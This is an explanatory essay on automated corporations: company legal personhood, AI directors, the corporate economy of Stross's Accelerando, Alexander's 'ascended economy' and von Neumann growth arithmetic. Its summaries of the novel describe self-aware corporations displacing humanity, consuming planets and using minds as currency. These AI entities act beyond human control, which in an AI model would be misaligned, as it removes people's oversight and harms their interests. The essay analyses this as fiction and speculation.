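# Automated Corporations and an Economy Without People

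## Legal persons, and the five jobs people do in an economy

An automated company uses software and machines instead of employees to do its ordinary business. Lawyers, economists and novelists have all asked whether companies could keep trading and growing if people no longer worked for them, managed them, owned them or bought anything from them. The law already treats a company as separate from the people in it.

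### What makes a company a legal person

A legal person is anything that can own property, make contracts, sue, and be sued under the law. Human beings are natural persons, and companies are artificial ones.

Suppose a woman sets up a company to run a bakery and puts $20,000 of her savings into it. The company buys a delivery van, which belongs to the company, not to her. An employee on his delivery round runs a red light and hits a cyclist. The cyclist sues the company, and perhaps the driver as well. The court awards the cyclist $100,000, but the company has only $60,000, including the insurance payout. He can collect all $60,000 if the company owes nobody else. The baker loses the $20,000 she put in, but she does not owe the remaining $40,000, so she keeps her house.

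Her protection is limited liability, the rule that a company's owners can lose what they put in but do not owe its debts. The reverse rule protects the company from her debts. If she runs up gambling debts, the casino cannot seize the van. *Foundations of Corporate Law* (Armour, Hansmann and colleagues, 2017) calls this "entity shielding" and splits it into two parts. The company's creditors have first claim on its property, ahead of the owner's personal creditors. Neither the owner nor her creditors can withdraw her share of that property at will, which would break up a working business. Ordinary partnerships usually have the priority rule but lack the protection against withdrawal.

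Limited liability is hardest to defend in cases like the van crash. A bank that lends to the bakery knows the rule and can charge more interest or ask the baker for a personal guarantee, but the cyclist had no chance to bargain. Armour and colleagues think the good reasons for limited liability mostly do not apply to people in his position, and they doubt that companies need it against their claims.

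Courts have still upheld it against them. John Walkovszky sued after a New York taxi hit him. The company that owned the taxi had two cabs and, by his account, only the $10,000 of insurance per cab that the law required. One of its shareholders, William Carlton, held stock in ten such two-cab companies. In *Walkovszky v Carlton* (1966), the New York Court of Appeals dismissed the claim against Carlton personally, as Walkovszky had pleaded it. The majority held that if the compulsory insurance was too low, the legislature should fix it. The judges let him try again, since courts will "pierce the corporate veil" and hold an owner liable if he is really doing business on his own account, for instance by moving his own money in and out of the company. Judge Keating dissented, arguing that the organizers had deliberately underfunded these companies to escape responsibility for accidents that were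 bound to happen.

A company also has no natural lifespan. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many large American companies, a corporation has "perpetual succession", meaning no fixed end date, unless its founding certificate sets a term. A corporation can still dissolve itself, and the state's attorney general can go to court to dissolve one that has exceeded its powers. Watson (2021), in *Viewing Artificial Persons in the AI Age Through the Lens of History*, borrows an example from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Peugeot, the French carmaker, employed about 200,000 people in 2008. If a disaster killed them all and destroyed every factory, the company would still exist and could borrow money, hire new staff and rebuild.

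A company cannot sign for a loan itself, so the law designates people whose decisions count as the company's own, with the board of directors at the top. Shareholders elect the board and can replace it, but they do not run the business day to day. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter puts the company's affairs under the board's direction and requires every director to be a natural person. Britain's *Companies Act 2006* requires at least one human director and lets other companies fill the remaining seats. Parliament has since passed a rule requiring all directors to be human, but as of August 2026 it was in force only for specified purposes.

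Nobody has got around these rules just by announcing that a program is a director. In 2014 a Hong Kong venture capital firm was widely said to have put a computer program, Vital, on its board. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, reports that the program held no office under Hong Kong law, and that the managing partner later conceded the firm had only treated it as an observer. In the *Hastings Law Journal*, Daeenabi argues that American law should change to let companies appoint AI directors alongside human ones.

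Watson thinks such a change would matter less than people expect. She argues that boards already serve the company's pool of capital rather than the wishes of particular shareholders, so companies are "already almost automated entities". That may be a fair description of what directors aim at, but directors are still people whom a court can summon.

### From medieval towns to the Dutch East India Company

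Artificial persons are older than business companies. Pagano (2026) explains in *The corporation from the Middle Ages to intellectual monopoly capitalism* that medieval towns, guilds, monastic orders and universities needed corporate status to secure their independence. The idea of a *persona ficta*, a person that exists only in law, dates from the same period. Merchants did without corporate status for a long time. Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker (2010), in *An Admiralty for Asia*, describe sixteenth-century traders who formed a partnership for a single voyage, sold the cargo when the ship came home, and divided the proceeds. Trade with Asia required more money, and investors had to commit it for longer.

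President Javier Milei of Argentina invokes the Dutch East India Company in his case for automated companies. The company received its charter in 1602 for a limited term, which The Globalist's *The World's First Corporations* gives as 21 years. It acquired some features of the modern corporation only later. *The Emergence of the Corporate Form* (2013) traces how they arrived: in 1612 the state overrode the shareholders' rights and locked their capital in, and in 1623 the directors gained general limited liability. Although the company was a private firm, it had the public task of carrying the war against Spain to Asia. Gelderblom and colleagues call it a hybrid and find that it answered more to the Estates General, the highest political body of the Dutch Republic, than to its investors.

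The English East India Company followed. Historians usually date its permanent capital to a charter of 1657, but *The Legal and Political Foundations of Permanent Capital* disputes this because no copy of the charter survives and the company's minutes contain evidence against it. Limited liability for ordinary shareholders became standard in English company law only in the mid-nineteenth century, and Armour and colleagues note that shareholders in California were personally liable for corporate debts until 1931.

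### A company run by an AI, and an AI as a person

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as ordering stock or sending payments, instead of only answering questions. Suppose the baker hands her purchasing to an agent, and it orders flour. The company owns the flour and is bound by the contract, and if the bill goes unpaid, the miller sues the company. Legally, the agent is equipment, like the oven. Chesterman points out that such arrangements are routine in high-frequency trading, where algorithms strike deals with other algorithms on behalf of ordinary legal persons.

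If the AI itself were a legal person, it would own the flour and owe the miller, and a victim would sue it rather than the company. The AI would need property of its own for the victim to collect anything. Chesterman believes most legal systems could create such a status, but argues that the usual reasons for doing so do not show that they should. In a company without owners, an AI in charge might be able to use the company's legal personhood without having any of its own. The two arrangements would then differ little in practice, though they would remain distinct in law.

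Neither arrangement settles whether an AI is conscious (has experiences) or has moral standing (has interests that count for their own sake). Lawmakers and courts have granted legal personhood to a river in New Zealand and to temples in India. For centuries, legal systems also denied full personhood to women and to enslaved people, who plainly were conscious and had moral standing. Chesterman quotes the philosopher John Dewey, who wrote in 1926 that "person" signifies "what law makes it signify". He also finds that writers on AI shift between two kinds of reason for granting personhood. One is that it would be useful, for example so that there is someone to sue. The other is that a sufficiently humanlike machine would deserve it. Usefulness alone is enough to justify a company's personhood, and Armour and colleagues treat the term as a handy label for a set of rules about property, authority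 and lawsuits.

### Five roles

People do at least five jobs in the economic life of the bakery:

- Workers make the bread and deliver it.
- Managers decide what to bake, whom to hire and when to borrow. Directors belong here, along with the officers they appoint.
- Owners, whom the law often calls members, hold the right to control the company, usually by electing its directors, and the right to its profits. A shareholder is one kind of member.
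- Consumers buy the bread and eat it.
- Enforcers make property and promises stick. They are the judges, the officials who keep the company register, and the police.

A baker who works alone is the worker, manager and owner, and probably also a consumer of the bread, so these roles are easy to confuse. The thought experiments, laws and trials relevant to automated companies differ in which roles they remove people from, and few remove people from all five.

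When machines do the baking and a driverless van makes the deliveries, the company no longer needs workers, but its owner still receives the profits and its board still meets. If the van crashes, there is no driver to sue for carelessness, so the victim can sue only the company. If software also takes over the managing, the owner can still vote to replace the directors or sell the business, and the Delaware and British rules still require a human director.

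A corporation can have a board, staff and customers without having owners. Armour and colleagues describe nonprofit corporations as firms with no owners, because nobody in them may hold both the right to control the firm and the right to its profits. They add that a number of successful industrial firms are organized this way. When a corporation does have owners, they need not be human. The Delaware Code allows one corporation to hold and vote shares in another, so someone tracing the bakery's ownership might pass through several companies before reaching a human.

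In the Peugeot example, the company survives the disaster because new people can fill the empty posts. This shows that the company doesn't need any particular person, but not that it could do without people altogether.

The consumer's role is final consumption, which means buying something to use it rather than to produce something else, as when a customer buys a loaf for breakfast. Investment demand is buying machines, buildings and other capital to produce more later, as when the bakery buys an oven. Flour is neither, because the bakery uses it up in making bread and the price of the loaf already includes its cost. The category depends on the purpose of the purchase. A van dealer gets paid whether a family buys a van for camping trips, which is consumption, or a bakery buys the same model for deliveries, which is investment.

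Many firms sell only to other businesses. A maker of brake pads sells to a maker of vans, which sells to a bakery. If human customers vanished, these companies would keep their legal personhood, property and owners, but they might lack orders, which company law cannot remedy.

Enforcers are the easiest to overlook because they are not on the company's payroll. But the baker could not have built her company from private contracts alone. She can promise her bank that its claim on the van will come before the casino's, but the casino never agreed to this and need not honour it. Only a general rule of law binds both the bank and the casino, which is why Armour and colleagues count entity shielding among the things that private agreement cannot replace. The state also has to provide the procedures for lawsuits.

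Companies do some of this work themselves. Pagano describes how top managers at General Motors came to settle disputes between divisions much as judges would, and courts generally leave such decisions alone if the managers made them in good faith. The Dutch East India Company even fought a war. But a manager's ruling binds only people inside the firm. The cyclist and the bakery have no boss in common, so the cyclist needs a court, and someone to enforce its judgment if the bakery will not pay.

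## The economy of Accelerando

*Accelerando* (Stross, 2005) follows three generations of one family as companies and machines take over the economy from human beings. Its nine chapters first appeared as linked stories in *Asimov's Science Fiction* between June 2001 and December 2004, and Stross has released the whole novel online for free. He told Locus Online that it started as a single story, "Lobsters", which seemed to need a sequel. The novel never presents its economy as a theory, so readers have to piece it together from lawsuits, sales pitches and arguments between characters, some of whom are lying.

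A joke in the first chapter foreshadows much of what follows. The American government has broken up Microsoft, and the resulting companies have automated their legal work. They create subsidiaries, sell shares in them and swap ownership so quickly that by the time a tax demand arrives, the company it targets no longer exists, although the same staff are still writing the same software in the same offices in Mumbai.

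### Manfred Macx's companies

Manfred Macx, the first of the family, is an inventor who gives his patents away. The people he has made rich pay for his hotels and flights. *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models in the Wake of Trans/Posthuman* (Marszalski, 2021) traces this way of life to Robert Levin's essay on "agalmics", the study of how to produce and share goods that are not scarce, such as free software.

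In the second chapter, a lawyer phones Macx about a lawsuit against a company called agalmic.holdings.root.184.97.AB5. Macx has never heard of it. He looks it up and finds that its president, secretary and chair are three other companies, each of which owns a third of its shares. It belongs to a network of more than 16,000 companies that his software has set up.

Each company in the network runs a program, has three directors and is a director of three others. Macx says on the phone that the companies' rules are in Python, but the narrator later says Macx invented a language for them. A company's directors send it instructions, which can include orders to send further instructions to the companies it directs. Central software files the accounts and votes in new directors. Some of the companies hold patents and trade on online marketplaces, while others only direct other companies. Stross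 compares the network to Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to the state of their neighbours, so that complicated patterns grow out of a simple rule.

Macx could not register these companies in Delaware or Britain, because both require human directors. The shareholdings are less of an obstacle, and some real legal devices come close to removing the people at the top as well.

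Macx wants the network to plan an economy. Its companies work out where resources should go within the network, as a Soviet planning office tried to do, and trade with outsiders like any other business. He expects it to outperform the market and offers it to Gianni Vittoria, a former Italian economics minister and professor of Marxist economics.

Gianni admires the system but turns it down. He agrees that computers could in principle have done this kind of planning since the 1980s, and he likes that the companies need no people. But he objects that they must not direct people either, because that would enslave people "to an abstract machine". Macx replies that his system decides only where supplies go, and that the market is also an abstract machine, and a lousy one. The network never plans Italy's economy in the chapter, so Macx's claim that it is better than markets goes untested.

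Macx's estranged wife Pamela, an American tax auditor, wants a divorce settlement, and her lawyers file automated lawsuits against the companies. Within 22 hours they have sued half of them, some for age discrimination or wrongful dismissal, although none of the companies has ever had an employee. A new suit arrives every sixteen seconds. Software can found a company or file a complaint almost instantly, but the courts still work at human speed, and Macx calculates that a week of these suits would saturate every court in the United States.

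The network therefore has no workers, and software does nearly all the managing. Macx's new partner, Annette, tells him that even the Soviets, who abolished capitalists, needed managers. She becomes chief operations officer of the company at the root of the network, mainly because somebody has to deal with the lawsuits. The network also ultimately has human owners. Companies lower down own one another in circles, but Macx sells a controlling interest in the root company to a Dutch investment firm that belongs, through a shell company, to the Italian Communist Party's pension trust.

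At the end of the chapter, Macx uses the network to free a large archive of twentieth-century music from a criminal cartel that claims the copyright. The network now has 1,048,575 companies, which pass the rights around so fast that each song stays with one company for about fifty milliseconds. They license the music free of charge to anyone who asks. Macx signs his share of the profits over to Pamela but gives her no control, separating two rights that an owner normally holds together. Stross explains this stage more fully than any later one. It needs only cheap software and a legal system that treats every registered company as a separate person.

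### Shells for software and for a daughter

The music is partly a rehearsal for defending AIs and uploaded minds, which are copies of brains run as software. Macx tells Annette that they will need protection against legal threats once someone creates them. In the first chapter, a voice that claims to be an AI belonging to the former KGB phones Macx and asks to defect. It is terrified of software licences, and points out that humans needn't worry about a cereal company repossessing their small intestines for digesting unlicensed food. Copyright holders can make that sort of claim against a mind made of code, but a company can own the code and defend it in court.

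By the sixth chapter this has become routine. Macx's daughter Amber says that "we give our AIs corporations to make them legal entities". Her "we" implies that people still provide the corporations.

Amber owes her own freedom to a similar device. She grows up with Pamela, who has taken out an injunction to keep Macx away from her. The injunction does not mention Annette, so Annette sends Amber a birthday present: a company registered in Yemen that exists only to own slaves. In Stross's fictional version of Yemeni law, Amber can sell herself to this company, which then becomes liable for her actions and her upkeep. A chain of other companies owns the Yemeni one, and a trust fund with Amber as its main beneficiary owns the chain. When she comes of age, she will control the chain and can cancel the contract. Until then, the trust protects the company from hostile takeovers.

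Amber uses the company to leave for Jupiter on a commercial expedition. Most of the workers are children, because they use less of the ship's life-support supplies than adults. They work twelve-hour days for stock options. Software handles much of the finance and law, but none of the five roles has disappeared. The crew still has to send American officials an environmental form listing any standing water near a proposed mine on an airless moon.

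The slavery contract depends partly on Islamic law, so Pamela petitions the only Islamic judge beyond the orbit of Mars, a scholar named Sadeq. He doubts at first that he has jurisdiction, and invites her to find a legal basis for it. A chain of companies can move a person out of one court's reach, but another court may then claim her. Amber eventually avoids this by founding a small state near Jupiter, with Sadeq as its judge. The ruler and judge are both human, but one defendant in their court is a "semisentient corporate pyramid scheme" that is trying to convert every other intelligence in the region.

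### Economics 2.0

The narrator says that the human species makes itself obsolete in the 2050s. He gives the immediate cause as "an attack of self-aware corporations", new kinds of mind that arose from the combination of international business law and computers modelled on brains. A consortium of energy brokers has broken up Mercury, and Venus is a cloud of debris. Hundreds of millions of people have uploaded themselves, and billions refuse to. Stross has already introduced companies that own themselves and run on code, but he does not describe how the first one became self-aware.

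About twenty years later, Economics 2.0 displaces capitalism. In a passage Marszalski quotes, the narrator calls it "superior deterministic resource allocation algorithms" and says it made the last great trading empire, run from Hong Kong, obsolete. It sounds much like the planning system Macx tried to sell to the Italians, except that nobody seeks Gianni's consent this time.

Macx's grandson Sirhan explains that workers who lose their jobs under capitalism can try to retrain, but a human being can no more retool for Economics 2.0 than retrain as a seagull. Uploading does not solve the problem. The first people to upload could copy themselves to get more done, but the copies were still human and could not work effectively outside human limits. Going further meant adding mental extensions that replace a person's continuous train of consciousness with a log of bids and requests passing between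 software agents. Sirhan calls the result "incredibly efficient and flexible", but says it is no longer a conscious human being.

Inside Economics 2.0, the first four roles have therefore closed to ordinary people. They think too slowly and in the wrong form to work or manage there, and owning things is risky too. A colony orbiting Saturn that takes in people who want to stay human warns newcomers that signing a contract with an Economics 2.0 entity is like giving their bank details to an email swindler. The colonists still consume, but in their own economy, where food, water, air, power, housing and plain clothing are free and people pay for everything else. As for enforcement, Sirhan describes agents settling bids and requests among themselves and mentions no court that a cheated human could turn to.

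Stross's human characters call the resulting minds the Vile Offspring. These minds take apart the inner solar system and turn it into computronium, matter arranged to compute as much as possible. The end product is a Matrioshka brain, named after the Russian nesting doll. It consists of shells of tiny computers around the sun, each running on the waste heat of the shell inside it. The innermost orbits are nearly hot enough to melt iron, and the outermost are as cold as liquid nitrogen. Amber's father estimated that such a structure could house a hundred billion times as many uploaded inhabitants as Earth has people. Building it takes an enormous amount of raw material, so the narrator expects a war over the silicon and rare elements that humans have.

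That accounts for the dismantling of planets, if somebody wants the computing power. Stross is much vaguer about who wants it. If the minds build computers to build more computers, their economy runs on investment demand, and the reader may wonder what the investment is for. If they build computers to live in, the computers are final consumption, much like houses. Macx assumed the second in his estimate, since he pictured uploaded people living inside the shells. But Sirhan's participants have replaced their continuous selves with transaction logs, and it is hard to say what they would enjoy.

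Accelerando also asserts the victory of Economics 2.0 with little argument. Sirhan explains why humans lose, but the only support he gives for the claim that these algorithms beat every other way of running an economy is the word "superior". A corporate mind that Amber meets among the aliens gives a little more argument. It tells her that individuality is a barrier to the transfer of information and makes a capitalist economy less efficient, though she has good reasons not to trust it.

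### Companies that outlived their makers

Amber meets this mind after she and her crew upload themselves and travel in a ship the size of a drinks can to a brown dwarf (a dim, failed star) three light-years away. An alien router orbits the brown dwarf as part of a communications network that links many stars. They transmit themselves through it and end up inside an old Matrioshka brain, where a ghostly figure tells Amber that humans are extinct and that she is 80,000 light-years from home, though her robot cat puts the distance at sixteen light-years.

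The ghost is a corporation. According to the cat, the main form of life in the place is a corporate ecosystem of "legal instruments breeding and replicating", which mug passing minds and use them as money. The ghost tells Amber that it banked her on arrival "against future options trades in human species futures". The structure's builders seem to have vanished from all five roles, yet Amber's companion Pierre explains that bandwidth and matter are still scarce.

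Debt has survived too. The crew make a deal with a creature they call the Slug, a company that has defaulted and disguised itself as a member of an extinct species so that its creditors will not recognise it. Before it agrees, the Slug asks whether "self-owned corporate entities" can enter into contracts where Amber comes from. Pierre promises that she can change the law of her small state to suit it. Stross plays the scene for laughs, but it fits the point about enforcers, because a company with no owner, staff or living founder still runs from its creditors and wants a jurisdiction that will recognise it.

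The crew get home by fraud. Sadeq turns the simulated palace where the aliens had trapped him into a copy of an Iranian city, filled with mindless human figures. The Slug helps lure a group of scavengers, the Wunch, into these empty bodies. Amber then trades the city to the ghost for a way out, passing it off as a complete human civilisation, and the Slug supplies laser power for the voyage. The fraud works because the corporations treat conscious minds as currency and cannot detect counterfeits.

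The characters admit that they are guessing about what happened to the builders. Su Ang, one of the crew, thinks they grew too specialised for the one place they had built. Pierre imagines a young civilisation that joins the network and spends everything it has on luxuries, including its own minds, until only the companies remain, though he agrees with Amber that this is idle speculation. Amber suspects that an early corporate predator built the routers as a trap to bring in victims, then died out and left them running. She also wonders whether intelligent life is just a stage in the evolution of corporations.

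These corporations have lasted, but nothing in the chapter suggests that they are growing. Amber calls such places burned out. The corporations also depend on newcomers, because they use minds from elsewhere as money. The ghost begs Amber to save its hub from being cut off from the network. Pierre and Su Ang describe scavengers living in a ruin, which is a much weaker claim than that companies could build a thriving economy for one another.

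### Readings of the novel

Marszalski calls the book a dystopian take on the future of human economic life. He compares it with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, which warns that competition among artificial minds might leave "no niche for mental architectures of a human kind". Bostrom fears that beings that maximise their fitness will crowd out beings that care about humour, love, art and friendship for their own sake. Marszalski finds the same fear in Sirhan's account of Economics 2.0. He reads the Saturn colony as Stross's answer, a place where people adopt some of the new technology but stay out of the new economy.

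The comparison with Bostrom is useful because it adds a selection process that Stross's "superior" leaves out, one whose winners need not pursue anything people would recognise as worthwhile. Marszalski also likens the colony to what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top. That seems strained, because the colonists run a refuge beside minds far richer and more capable than they are, and can hardly set rules for them. Marszalski also says energy and computing power are no longer scarce under the new economics. That may hold for a while around our own sun, but in the alien Matrioshka brain, where the process is much further along, the companies fight over matter and bandwidth.

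Other readers find the book more cheerful or more practical. The LessWrong post *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story* presents the novel as a detailed example of a future in which AI becomes very powerful but rival forces stay in balance and something like a regular economy continues. The post describes such a future as unlikely but the broad strokes of the novel as still fairly reasonable. In the Hacker News thread *Accelerando (2005)* (eamag, 2026), one reader called parts of the book prophecies that are coming true. Another said that asking who will buy the products when everybody is jobless shows a lack of imagination. A third objected that companies make things because someone with money wants them, even if only ten trillionaires have any. The novel doesn't settle that argument, because Stross shows the companies trading but leaves it unclear what they want the goods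 for.

Stross joined the same discussion under the name cstross. He said the direction was already obvious when he wrote "Lobsters" in 1998, and told readers not to let anyone call the novel techno-optimistic or pro-AI, because "by the end of the book our entire species is extinct". He wrote that people survive only as simulations or memories, recalled by something "arguably not alive". He rejects the hopeful reading without quite calling the book a warning. His account of the ending is also bleaker than Marszalski's, in which some people find a refuge. Stross has since argued, outside his fiction, that corporations are already a slow kind of AI.

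## Two firms that sell only to each other

Stross's alien corporations scavenge in the ruins of a civilisation. In Scott Alexander's essay *Ascended Economy?* (2016), published on his blog Slate Star Codex, companies go on mining, manufacturing and growing after people have dropped out of the economy. Alexander presents the scenario as speculation, loosely inspired by the philosopher Nick Land.

### From a battery company to an ascended economy

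Alexander starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor believes that technology will improve the human race, the workers support their families, the chief executive wants a very big yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. At the end of the chain, a mother buys a car to take her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but everyone connected with it wants the profit or the battery for some further purpose.

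The company then replaces the inventor with a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by varying them and keeping the best. It replaces the workers with robots and the chief executive with a superintelligent program. Each change raises profits, so an ordinary company might well make all of them. Only the shareholders and customers are still people, and Alexander replaces them too. A venture capital fund run by an algorithm becomes the owner, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials. Finally, he imagines the same changes everywhere. Automated banks lend to automated companies, which build mines, railways and factories and sell robots to one another. He calls this economy "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless", though it would show all the usual signs of growth.

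The story removes people from four of the five roles, but profit explains only some of these steps. An owner gains by replacing expensive workers and managers, but not by giving up ownership. Alexander's route to automated ownership is a machine investor combined with a DAO, an organization in which programs on a blockchain control the rules and the money. This fund would have an edge over Wall Street because it would not have to pay hedge fund managers large sums. But in his description, people send the fund their money and expect more back, so they still own everything indirectly. He suspects that humans will always be the "stockholders of last resort", since a human must have invested in the first company, though he asks whether this is right. It need not be, because a nonprofit corporation has no owners.

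### The steel and robot loop

Alexander invents two companies that need no customers except each other. One buys steel and makes mining robots, which it sells for money, or for steel if the steel is cheap enough. The other buys mining robots and sells steel on similar terms. He calls the second a "steel-mining company", so it presumably smelts its own ore. He imagines the pair filling the universe with steel and robots whether or not anybody else wants either. They form a closed production loop, a set of firms whose outputs are all used as inputs by firms in the same set.

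He has two doubts about it. First, the real economy is far more complicated, and he says he does not understand it well enough to judge whether a self-sustaining economy could form such a loop, though he adds that one would be enough. Second, he offers what he calls a causal-historical argument. The first companies must have sold to humans, the next ones sold to those companies, and so on, so every company exists because of some human want further down the chain. He concludes that no one would pay to set up a closed loop, because no one wants one.

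Alexander suggests that such a loop might form by accident. Two pricing programs once reacted to each other until they had raised the price of a book on fly genetics to more than $20 million. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from the nearest human customer, and each layer is slightly "skew" to what the next one wants, the mine may end up doing something no human has any use for. Alexander also mentions a plan to put floating platforms halfway between New York and London so that traders could exploit the time light takes to cross the Atlantic, and he is not sure whose needs it serves.

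The book is weak evidence. The programs did keep reacting to each other without anyone intending it, but they only changed a number on a website, and neither used the other's product to make anything. The hundred layers show how companies might come to serve people badly, but not how they might stop serving people altogether. A simpler reply to the historical argument is that a steel mill founded to supply carmakers can survive losing all of them if robot makers buy as much steel. The mill's history explains why somebody built it, but whether it keeps running depends on its present orders and costs.

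Economists argued about a similar loop more than a century ago. The Russian economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky imagined that machines had replaced every worker except one, and that the capitalists preferred saving to consuming. Industry would then use coal and iron to produce more coal and iron until the minerals ran out. The Bolshevik theorist Nikolai Bukharin (1925), in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*, quotes the passage with contempt and writes that if the last worker produced coal and iron only for the sake of coal and iron, his bosses might as well make him "spit at the ceiling all day long". Bukharin's objection is that the loop would have no purpose, which does not show that it could not run.

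In *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913), Rosa Luxemburg attacked the proof instead. Tugan-Baranovsky had taken a diagram from Marx, put in different figures, and treated the sums as evidence about the world. She wrote that accumulation of this kind can continue as long as the ink and paper last. Her objection applies to any made-up example, including the one below, until someone puts in real figures.

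### Von Neumann's growth model

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate whether such a loop can grow, and how fast. He presented the model at Princeton in 1932 and published it in German later that decade, and it appeared in English as von Neumann (1945), *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*. The economist Richard Goodwin reviewed the German version for a colleague and dismissed it as a piece of mathematical ingenuity. He later admitted that it was one of the great works of the century (quoted in HET Website, *Von Neumann System*).

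In the model, industries make goods from one another's goods, and production can run in a circle. A process is a recipe that turns some goods into others over one year. The table defines the symbols and gives their values for an invented version of Alexander's loop. In this version, making a ton of steel wears out 0.05 robots, or one robot for every 20 tons. Making a robot uses up 8 tons of steel and 0.2 robots.

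| Symbol | Meaning | In the steel and robot loop |
|---|---|---|
| aᵢⱼ | amount of good j that process i uses up | 0.05 robots per ton of steel; 8 tons of steel and 0.2 robots per robot |
| bᵢⱼ | amount of good j that process i produces | 1 ton of steel; 1 robot |
| xᵢ | intensity, or how much process i runs | 10.8 tons of steel for every robot made |
| α | factor by which the whole economy grows each year | 1.35 |
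| yⱼ | price of good j | 1 for a ton of steel; 14.8 for a robot |
| β | interest factor, which is 1 plus the interest rate | 1.35 |

Two conditions tie the symbols together. The sign Σ means "add up", over all processes in the first condition and over all goods in the second:

α Σᵢ aᵢⱼxᵢ ≤ Σᵢ bᵢⱼxᵢ for every good j

β Σⱼ aᵢⱼyⱼ ≥ Σⱼ bᵢⱼyⱼ for every process i

The first condition means that next year's production cannot use more of any good than this year's production supplies. If some of a good is left over, its price is zero. The second condition means that no process earns more than the going rate of interest, because competition would bid the extra profit away. If a process earns less, nobody uses it. Von Neumann proved that a solution always exists and that α and β are equal. Their common value depends only on the available recipes, and it is the fastest growth those recipes allow.

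Suppose the robot firm starts the year with 1,000 robots and the steel firm with 10,806 tons of steel. The robot firm trades 730 robots for all the steel and keeps the other 270. During the year, the steel firm wears out its 730 robots making about 14,600 tons of steel. The robot firm uses up its 270 robots and all its steel making 1,351 new robots. Both stocks are now 35% larger, and the firms can repeat the exchange on a larger scale.

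A mathematician would get the same answer by arranging the input requirements in a grid, the input matrix:

| | To make 1 ton of steel | To make 1 robot |
|---|---|---|
| Tons of steel used up | 0 | 8 |
| Robots used up | 0.05 | 0.2 |

The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is 0.74, so when the firms hold the two goods in the right proportion, making a year's output uses up 74% as much of each good as it produces. Dividing 1 by 0.74 gives the growth factor, 1.35.

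Both firms grow at the same rate when a robot sells for 14.8 tons of steel, but both make a profit at any price between 10 and 20 tons. At 20 tons, the steel firm only breaks even, because it wears out a ton's worth of robot for every ton it makes. At 10 tons, the robot firm only breaks even, because making each robot uses up 8 tons of steel and robots worth another 2 tons. Alexander's companies trade only if the price is good enough, which it is for both firms between these limits.

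The loop stops growing if steel takes too many robots to make. At 0.05 robots per ton, making a new robot uses up 0.2 robots directly and another 0.4 for its 8 tons of steel. The total is 0.6, which leaves a surplus. At 0.1 robots per ton, the total is exactly 1, the largest eigenvalue is also 1, and growth is zero. Only one price, 10 tons of steel per robot, then suits both firms. At 0.15 robots per ton, the firms use up more than they make, so the loop shrinks by about 17% a year even if they keep buying from each other. Von Neumann's proof allows for this case, since α can be below 1.

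### Adding people back in

Suppose people now take 26% of the steel and robots at the end of each year. In the first year, when growth would have been 35%, they take about 3,800 tons of steel and 351 robots. That leaves the firms with the 10,806 tons and 1,000 robots they started with, so the loop does not grow. If people take 13%, it grows by about 17.5% a year, and if they take more than 26%, it shrinks. In this model, consumers slow the loop's growth, and the loop does not need them because each firm already has a buyer for everything it makes.

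That result depends on von Neumann's assumption that everyone reinvests all income beyond the necessities of life. He does not explain why they would. The arithmetic shows that the firms could keep growing without human customers, but not that anyone would want them to. The objection that nobody would be left to buy the output is partly about that missing motive.

The model also casts doubt on one of Alexander's reassurances. He imagines a philanthropist founding an automated charity to support mathematical research, and he expects such entities to stay marginal because their influence depends on their share of the money. But a charity that holds 0.1% of the economy will stay at that share only if it grows no faster than everything else. Suppose it reinvests everything at 35% while people consume 13% of the rest of the economy's output each year. If nobody intervenes, it becomes as large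 as the rest of the economy in about 50 years.

### Real figures

Luxemburg's demand for evidence about the world is easier to meet now, because governments publish input-output tables that record what each industry buys from the others. In *Even If Workers Could Live On Air*, Vienneau (2014) applied the same mathematics to 2001 tables for dozens of countries and regions. He set wages to zero, as if robots did all the work, including building robots. The maximum growth rate was 107% a year for the United States, 54% for China and 9% for Bulgaria.

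His results also bear on Alexander's worry about complexity. In the American tables, the goods that feed directly or indirectly into the growing system come from more than 40 industries, including coal, machinery, insurance and dairy products. Some of these industries would presumably drop out if there were no workers to feed. But a steel firm would still need electricity, electronics and transport, and the loop is closed only if it includes suppliers of all three.

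The most detailed calculation is in Damon Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, uses American tables for 2017 that cover about 400 industries. He also counts the machines and buildings each industry must own, and adds the cost of robots and the computers to control them. His shorter article, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), gives the main result, which is that a fully automated economy using existing production methods could double its output about once a year. Here too, growth does not require consumers, and it would slow to a doubling every 20 months if people consumed half the output.

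In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would rise from 1.1% of American output today to 17.1%, and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that energy production would take roughly four years to double the first time, because industries such as these make up too little of today's economy.

These figures are only a partial answer to Luxemburg. They describe existing industries, but apply only if AI and robots can do all the work in them at a reasonable cost. They also give the fastest growth possible if the owners reinvest accordingly. Someone who reposted Fin Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little information about how likely it is.

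### Ore, energy and land

The supply of iron ore for steel is finite, whereas von Neumann assumed that natural resources could expand without limit. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the world's iron ore reserves, the ore that is worth mining now, at 190 billion tons. Miners extract 2.5 billion tons a year. If extraction grew by 35% annually, the reserves would last about 11 years. Total resources, which include poorer and less certain deposits, exceed 800 billion tons, but mining all of it would add only about five years. Recycling worn-out robots would replace old steel but could not supply the extra steel that growth requires.

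Ore also becomes harder to extract before it runs out, which raises the number of robots used up per ton. Binder estimates that at ten times today's extraction, iron mining would need at most 1.4 times as much equipment per ton. If the total number of robots used up per ton of steel rose by the same factor, to 0.07, the loop would still grow by 17% a year. He concludes that geology does not constrain iron at any plausible scale, but the largest economy he considers is ten times today's size. A loop growing at 35% a year would pass that size in about eight years.

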